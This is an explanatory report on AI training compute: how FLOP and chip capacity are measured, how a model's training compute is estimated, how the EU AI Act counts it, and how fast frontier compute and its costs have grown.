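# Measuring AI Compute: Training Trends, the Share of High-End AI Chips, and Their Use in AI Governance

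## What is AI compute, and why do governments measure it?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can mean either the number of calculations a processor performs or the hardware that performs them. Developers need a great deal of compute because a modern AI model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and finding good values for them requires processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data.

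Governments became interested in compute because they have trouble measuring what a new AI system will be able to do and how much harm it could cause. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the real world, and nobody can run them until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, notes that a developer can estimate a model's training compute at the planning stage, and that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing how the model works. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable and to come from richer developers. That is the reasoning behind laws like the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

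### FLOP and FLOP/s

The "operations" here are floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip performs each second. The numbers are so large that published charts often use bigger units. For instance, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses petaFLOP, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations.

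An example shows how the count and the speed fit together. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They list the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, at a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, and they assume that a real training run achieves 30% of that speed (its utilisation). The time a single H100 would need is then

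2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.30 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or roughly 2,100 years. Ten thousand H100s would need about eleven weeks.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used both units. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at exactly that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

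### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) to train but only a few to run.

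Across all users, though, inference adds up to more compute than training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload, and a figure from Google that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to today's exact split, but because inference can take so large a share, a warehouse full of AI chips is weak evidence that anyone is training a large model there. Developers have also begun to improve results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, and measures of training compute don't include that extra computation.

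Much policy concentrates on training because that is the stage at which a developer still needs thousands of chips working together. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model on modest equipment.

### What an AI chip does that a laptop chip does not

The main processor in a laptop handles many kinds of jobs, largely one step after another. Training a model repeats the same few kinds of arithmetic on numbers that mostly do not depend on one another. AI chips are less versatile so that they can do huge numbers of these calculations at once. *AI Chips*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two more differences. AI chips work with less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process, and their designers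 speed up access to memory so that the arithmetic units are not left waiting for data. CSET estimated that these differences together make AI chips tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors. It calculated that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of ordinary progress in general-purpose chips.

A chip's speed in FLOP/s means little unless one knows which number format it refers to. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4.

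Many phones also contain circuits for AI, and a phone can slowly run a small image generator. But phones lack the fast connections that let thousands of data-centre chips work as one machine. They also use far less power than an AI chip, which draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Some AI chips are GPUs, which were developed from graphics hardware and can do many kinds of parallel arithmetic. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that other AI chips, such as Google's TPU, have a narrower design suited to the operations of deep learning. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term "AI chip" for high-end data-centre chips, a tiny share of all the chips in the world. Gaming cards are a borderline case, because it is physically possible to link many of them together to train a model, though with worse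 performance.

Because AI chips differ so much in speed, a plain count of them can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, but that those chips supplied over 66% of the computing capacity. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the conversion works like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

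Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy. The ratio uses the speed on the specification sheet and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which both affect how much of that speed a real job achieves.

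### One model's compute and the world's chips

In policy debates, "compute" can mean two quantities. One is the training compute of a particular model, a total in FLOP that is fixed once training ends. The other is the stock of chips, usually counted in H100-equivalents, which measures the capacity to do work rather than the work anyone has done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If all of them could join a single training run at 30% utilisation, they would repeat the training of GPT-4 in about an hour and a quarter. Nobody could do this in practice, but the comparison shows how little can be inferred about any one model from the world total.

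Different policies require different measurements. To apply a compute threshold, which places duties on the developers of large models, regulators need to know each model's training compute, but not the world's stock of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how US export controls use performance thresholds for individual chips to define which ones exporters may not freely sell to China. Judging whether the controls are working also requires an estimate of how many chips China has. Chip counts are also useful for monitoring large data centres and for public programmes that give researchers computing time.

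Sastry and colleagues point out that the two measurements can support each other. An inspector who knows a cluster's size can work out whether the cluster could have trained a model of a given size in the time available, and so whether a developer's declaration is plausible.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The three main technical ingredients of AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for governments to regulate, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies can produce it.

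Large AI computers are hard to hide because they use so much power. Amazon announced one with 20,000 H100s, which by one estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The leading machines are now larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, describes systems of more than 100,000 chips that consume as much power as a medium-sized city, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

 

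Satellite images, however, do not show what kind of hardware a data centre holds, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. That survey gathered public data on over 500 systems, which it estimates make up only 10–20% of existing capacity. A government that can demand records should be able to count a larger share.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity taken up by one customer's job is unavailable to anyone else. US export controls, which have withheld advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers since October 2022, depend on this ability to exclude others. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Smugglers do get chips past export controls, but they have to move every chip, whereas a single leaked file can be copied for everyone.

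Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they already record how much compute each customer uses. Suppose a customer has rented H100s for a million chip-hours. At 990 trillion operations per second, those chips can have performed at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about double that with 8-bit numbers, so the customer cannot have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model on them. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent, only measures such as citation counts. Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to measure, which is fair for hardware but goes a little far for the training compute of a model. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute that works across different designs and ways of training.

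A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's overview, updated in November 2026, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. The main exception is Huawei, which builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. With so few producers, a government could in principle record new chips as they leave the factory, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips that have already been resold.

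Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and data low on detectability and supply-chain concentration. These ratings are judgements, and some of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that rules on compute would cover. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, acknowledges the OpenAI connection and calls suspicion of bias healthy. Readers can easily check the physical facts behind the argument independently.

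### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute in governance. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require cloud companies and developers to report very large training runs, or set up an international registry in which chipmakers and resellers record each transfer of AI chips.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. The United States and Britain have public programmes intended to give academics AI computing they could not otherwise afford. Withholding chips from a rival country is also allocation, but it is meant to reduce access.

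Enforcement means responding to violations of a rule or making them impossible. A cloud company could refuse to run a large job until the developer hands over the results of a safety audit. More speculatively, manufacturers could design chips that connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, so that buyers could not build a machine big enough for frontier training. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that no such chips existed. The categories overlap, since a regulator might punish a company by cutting off its supply of chips. Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. They warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information and that control over compute could concentrate power, and they recommend exempting consumer-scale computing.

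Compute-based rules work best while powerful AI takes a great deal of compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that this condition weakens over time. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, and each dollar buys more operations every year, so the models that fall below a fixed limit become more capable. They expect the most capable models to remain within reach of compute-based rules for as long as additional compute keeps improving performance.

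## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Developers and outside researchers estimate a model's training compute from either the amount of arithmetic its design requires or the time its chips spent running. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it interprets the AI Act.

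### Counting operations

For a language model, the first method needs two numbers: how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trained on. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, because the computer calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to correct the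 layer before.

If a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest, Erben and colleagues count only four operations for each frozen parameter, because the computer never calculates an update for it. If a developer trains on the same data repeatedly, the token count includes every repetition. One of the Commission's example models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula uses about 10 trillion tokens.

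Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this version of the formula to compare open models. It estimates the training compute of Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

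The formula also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. Erben and colleagues consider the omission harmless for ordinary training, but they recommend a fuller formula if developers start to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

### Counting chip time

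The second method treats training as a job done by machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

The developer knows the first two terms, and the third is on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is harder to determine. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Erben and colleagues cite a wider range of 20–60%.

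Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer had stated only that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of one V100, an older Nvidia chip, running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%. Multiplying the peak rate by the utilisation and the training time gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

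An assumed utilisation can be badly wrong. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the first method, a model that small would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. It seems more likely that the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or that the hours include other work.

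### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for anyone to try both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the figure in the paper.

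For the second method, the chip time is in Meta's description of the model, which appears on a catalogue page, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. It lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (The larger total on the same page, 39.3 million, covers three models of different sizes.) Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit format that Meta used, and Meta reports utilisation of 38–43% at different stages. Taking 40%,

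(3.084 × 10⁷ hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Both methods give roughly 4 × 10²⁵, though the second figure is about 16% higher than the first. Someone who did not know Meta's utilisation and used the typical range of 30–50% would have estimated between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵.

Running at peak speed for 30.84 million hours, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The first method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%, a little below the range in Meta's paper. Much of this gap arises because the first method leaves out attention. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which includes attention and a stage of training on very long passages, comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raises the implied utilisation to 37%. The rest of the gap could be due to time lost to hardware failures, or to later fine-tuning that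 Meta included in the hours.

The methods usually agree less closely than this. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Llama this is about 4.1 × 10²⁵. A large gap between the figures would be a reason to look for a mistake or for compute the developer left out.

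The two methods are not fully independent. Nvidia's formula for utilisation divides the number of operations that the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done in the same time. An error in the operation count will therefore carry over into a chip-time estimate that uses utilisation measured this way.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating from chip time often forces it to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues favour chip time for regulation, because cloud companies could help check the hours and developers consider a model's design and dataset size more sensitive than their hardware use. I think both preferences are probably right for their purposes, since a developer has its own logs and doesn't need to guess the utilisation.

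### When the developer discloses nothing

Erben and colleagues write that developers don't usually report their training compute. When they don't, researchers have to reconstruct the inputs to the estimate. Epoch AI may infer the chip type from the company and the year, and take the cluster size and training time from press reports or comparable models. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on such second-hand reports.

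When there is too little information even for that, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. It checks the method by leaving out some of the results and seeing whether the estimates stay reasonable, and it also takes into account what it knows about the developer's hardware.

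This approach can give wrong estimates because better data or a better design can raise a model's scores without extra compute. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that relationship is already built into the estimates.

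Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each meant to describe a 90% interval:

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reports the figure, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31 times | Chips and training time are themselves estimates |

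GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group. Applying a factor of 31 to the earlier estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a range from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is well within that range. This may overstate the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute, because the label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. Still, an outside estimate this uncertain cannot settle which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. It is more useful for studying long-run trends. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold error corresponds to only about 17 months of growth.

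### What should count

The Llama calculation covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Other stages have grown since, so the total now depends more on what one includes.

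The Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which an explanatory passage in the Act defines as covering activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines also list exclusions, and those on experiments and memory match recommendations that the industry's own body had already made.

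| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training of earlier models whose weights the developer reuses | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | No |
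| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training software adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move but only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Applying the first method to the training examples alone would miss more than 99% of the total.

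The Commission's annex on training compute has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, but its general rule appears to cover the compute used both to generate the model's attempts and to update the model. The annex excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts. This exclusion could matter more as developers use more compute for training after the pre-training stage. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to this later training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

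Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is publicly accessible, in which case a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, since it could not have picked the 10 without the rest.

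Generating synthetic data can account for most of the total compute. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. But if the generating model is as large as the new one and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, compared with six to train on once. Actual shares are often lower. Epoch AI's article puts synthetic data generation at about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and describes that as a relatively extreme case.

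Erben and colleagues would have left out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data to train other models, though they acknowledged that the Act explicitly mentions synthetic data. Epoch AI excludes this compute from its estimates, so its published figure for a model can be lower than the one the developer would have to report in the EU. Developers may struggle to count this compute when another company's model generated the data, since they cannot see that company's hardware or the model's parameter count.

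A developer may train many smaller models to test ideas before the main run. The Commission excludes this work when it improves the final model only through lessons that people learned from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of leading AI developers, also excludes discarded versions of a model. These exclusions keep the count manageable, but a model's reported total can be well below the compute its developer used to create it.

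Excluding teacher models leaves out more compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's article describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Under the guidelines, the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total, even though the student could not have learned with so little compute without the teacher.

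**Fine-tuning an existing model.** Because the total is cumulative, a developer that fine-tunes another developer's model also has to count the compute already used to create it. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the original training compute, so the resulting model's total would still be about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines set a different compute threshold for whether the company that did the fine-tuning becomes legally responsible for the model.

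Training compute is harder to estimate when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of the ten, because the combination is unlikely to be ten times as capable, but they admit that developers could use such a rule to hide compute. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights in a combined model, which suggests a total of 10²⁶ FLOP.

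The Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 32-bit or 8-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same, arguing that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

Chips perform operations faster at lower precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach a compute threshold in about half the time on the same chips. An outsider who guesses the wrong format will misestimate the training compute by a factor of two.

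### The error that the EU allows

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. It expects them to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

A developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be within the margin even if the true total were as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. For the Llama model, the two estimates above differ by less than 30%. But the margin is narrower than the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods, and far narrower than Epoch AI's best confidence band, so only someone with access to the developer's records is likely to meet it reliably.

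The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will nevertheless base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has reserved the right to change its list of exclusions as training methods develop.

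## How fast has frontier training compute grown, and why?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard *Trends in AI*. The 90% confidence interval for this estimate is four- to sixfold growth a year.

Small differences between those rates compound. Over six years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 4,100, and sixfold growth multiplies it by about 47,000. According to the dashboard, compute among the five largest models has increased by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth.

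Developers kept spending on larger training runs because they produced better models. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale.

### How the trend is fitted

Epoch AI estimates growth from language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It plots the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fits a straight line. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives the rate. The current slope is 0.7 per year, so compute grows about fivefold each year (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

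Epoch AI's 2025 draft analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used 42 models and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6. The fitted trend line accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so growth over the period was fairly steady.

Epoch AI typically calculates intervals like these by drawing random samples from its list of models, refitting the line to each sample and measuring how much the slope varies. This shows how much the result depends on which models are on the list, but it can't correct for an error that all the recent estimates share.

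In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI also extrapolated from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute grew four to five times a year, the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have used 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This match is weaker evidence for the trend because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the growth rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have projected growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year.

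### Why other published rates differ

Published growth rates differ mostly because researchers included different models and years. The first row below is a 2018 OpenAI estimate, cited in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The other rows are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
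| State-of-the-art models | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Notable models | 2010–2022 | 4 times | 6 months |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest models, without two outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
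| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |

The often-quoted "doubling every six months" equals fourfold growth a year. It applies to notable models, which include any model with a highly cited paper, a record score on a well-known benchmark, historical importance or many users. Many are far smaller than the frontier models of their time.

Training compute for language models as a whole grew much faster because it started small. Around 2020, language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and after that their compute could only grow as fast as the frontier. Epoch AI therefore advises against treating the 9.5 figure as a rate that could continue.

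Growth at the frontier also seems to have slowed around 2018, possibly because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The size of the slowdown also depends on whether the data include two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

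### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The chip-time method from the previous section also shows where the growth came from. A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer or raising their utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three, using models that ranked among the ten largest at any time since 2018.

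| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Individual models show how much chip numbers have grown. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Chips have also become faster. The H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, which Nvidia launched five years earlier.

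Utilisation seems to have mattered less. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and these suggest that utilisation improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, so Epoch left it out of the breakdown.

The shares in the table use logarithms because the sources of growth multiply together, and the logarithms of multiplied quantities add up. For longer runs, the calculation is

ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.41 + ln 1.53) = 0.425 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 33%.

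This is why Epoch AI credits longer runs with a third of the growth since 2018. But its more recent figures give a lower share. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and total compute has grown five times a year, so the share is

ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.336 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 21%.

About half of the gap between a third and a fifth comes from using a slower growth rate for run length, 1.4 instead of 1.53. The 1.4 figure is based on 38 language models released after 2020, while the 1.53 figure is based on the ten largest models of any kind since 2018. Replacing 1.53 with 1.4 in the first calculation and keeping the same denominator gives 26%.

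The other half comes from the denominator, because shares of a smaller total are larger. The three growth rates in the table multiply to only about 3.6 times a year, well below five and also below the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for total compute in the same analysis. The rates don't multiply to that total because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models.

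For today's language models, a fifth is the better estimate of the share of compute growth that comes from longer training runs. Even with the ends of the two intervals that most favour longer runs, where run length grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and compute by a factor of four, the share is only 29%.

### Why runs beyond about nine months stop paying

A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can get more computing time by starting earlier, but this commits it to older chips and training methods. At some point, the extra time is worth less than the improvements the developer gives up.

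Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times more performance per dollar. Together, these make a dollar of training about 4.05 times as productive after a year's wait. If a run lasts *d* years and the developer fixes its chips and methods at the start, the result is proportional to

*d* ÷ 4.05^*d*.

This is largest when *d* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

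Under the same formula, runs a few months shorter or longer than the theoretical optimum of nine months do almost as well. A six-month run achieves 94% of the best result, and so does a twelve-month run, which uses twice as much chip time. An eighteen-month run achieves about 70%. A developer that has to pay for its chips therefore has good reason to stop well before nine months, and competition to release new models is another reason to stop early.

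Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to about eleven weeks on 16,384 chips, which is far below the limit on run length. Epoch AI extrapolates the trend in run length and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Much of this uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length falls below six months. An earlier version of the analysis also allowed for rising budgets, which shorten the best run because they favour waiting to start. Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight because developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run.

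Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only as fast as the hardware used for each run. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in compute by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length gives about 3.6 times a year, or a doubling every six and a half months. After three years, the largest run would use about 46 times as much compute, instead of 125 times. Epoch AI's 2025 draft, which recalculated each model's compute as if its hardware had run for exactly one year, found a slightly lower rate of 3.2 times a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

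Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. They could also spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Chip supply would eventually limit both approaches. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, and training runs that kept growing faster than that would come to require a very large share of the world's chips.

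### What the runs cost

The cost of training frontier models is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to the Epoch AI dashboard. An older estimate, in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), is equivalent to a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Compute has grown faster than cost because each operation has become cheaper. If compute grows fivefold a year while cost grows 3.5-fold, the cost per operation falls by 30% a year. This agrees well with the dashboard's separate finding that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Still, higher spending explains most of the growth in compute, 78% on a logarithmic scale.

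Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways and got the same result. First, it multiplied the hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. Second, it spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of electricity.

The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the prices Epoch AI assumed, electricity would have made up 5–13% of the total cost. The power needed for frontier training has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that it doubles each year, and attributes the slower growth to more efficient chips, lower-precision numbers and longer runs.

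If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a frontier run two years later would cost about $6 billion. The leading developers could probably afford that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total also covers research and serving customers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any one model.

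### The largest known run

Grok 4 had the largest publicly known training run. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still listed it as the record in September 2026. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much the company scaled up from Grok 3, its previous model.

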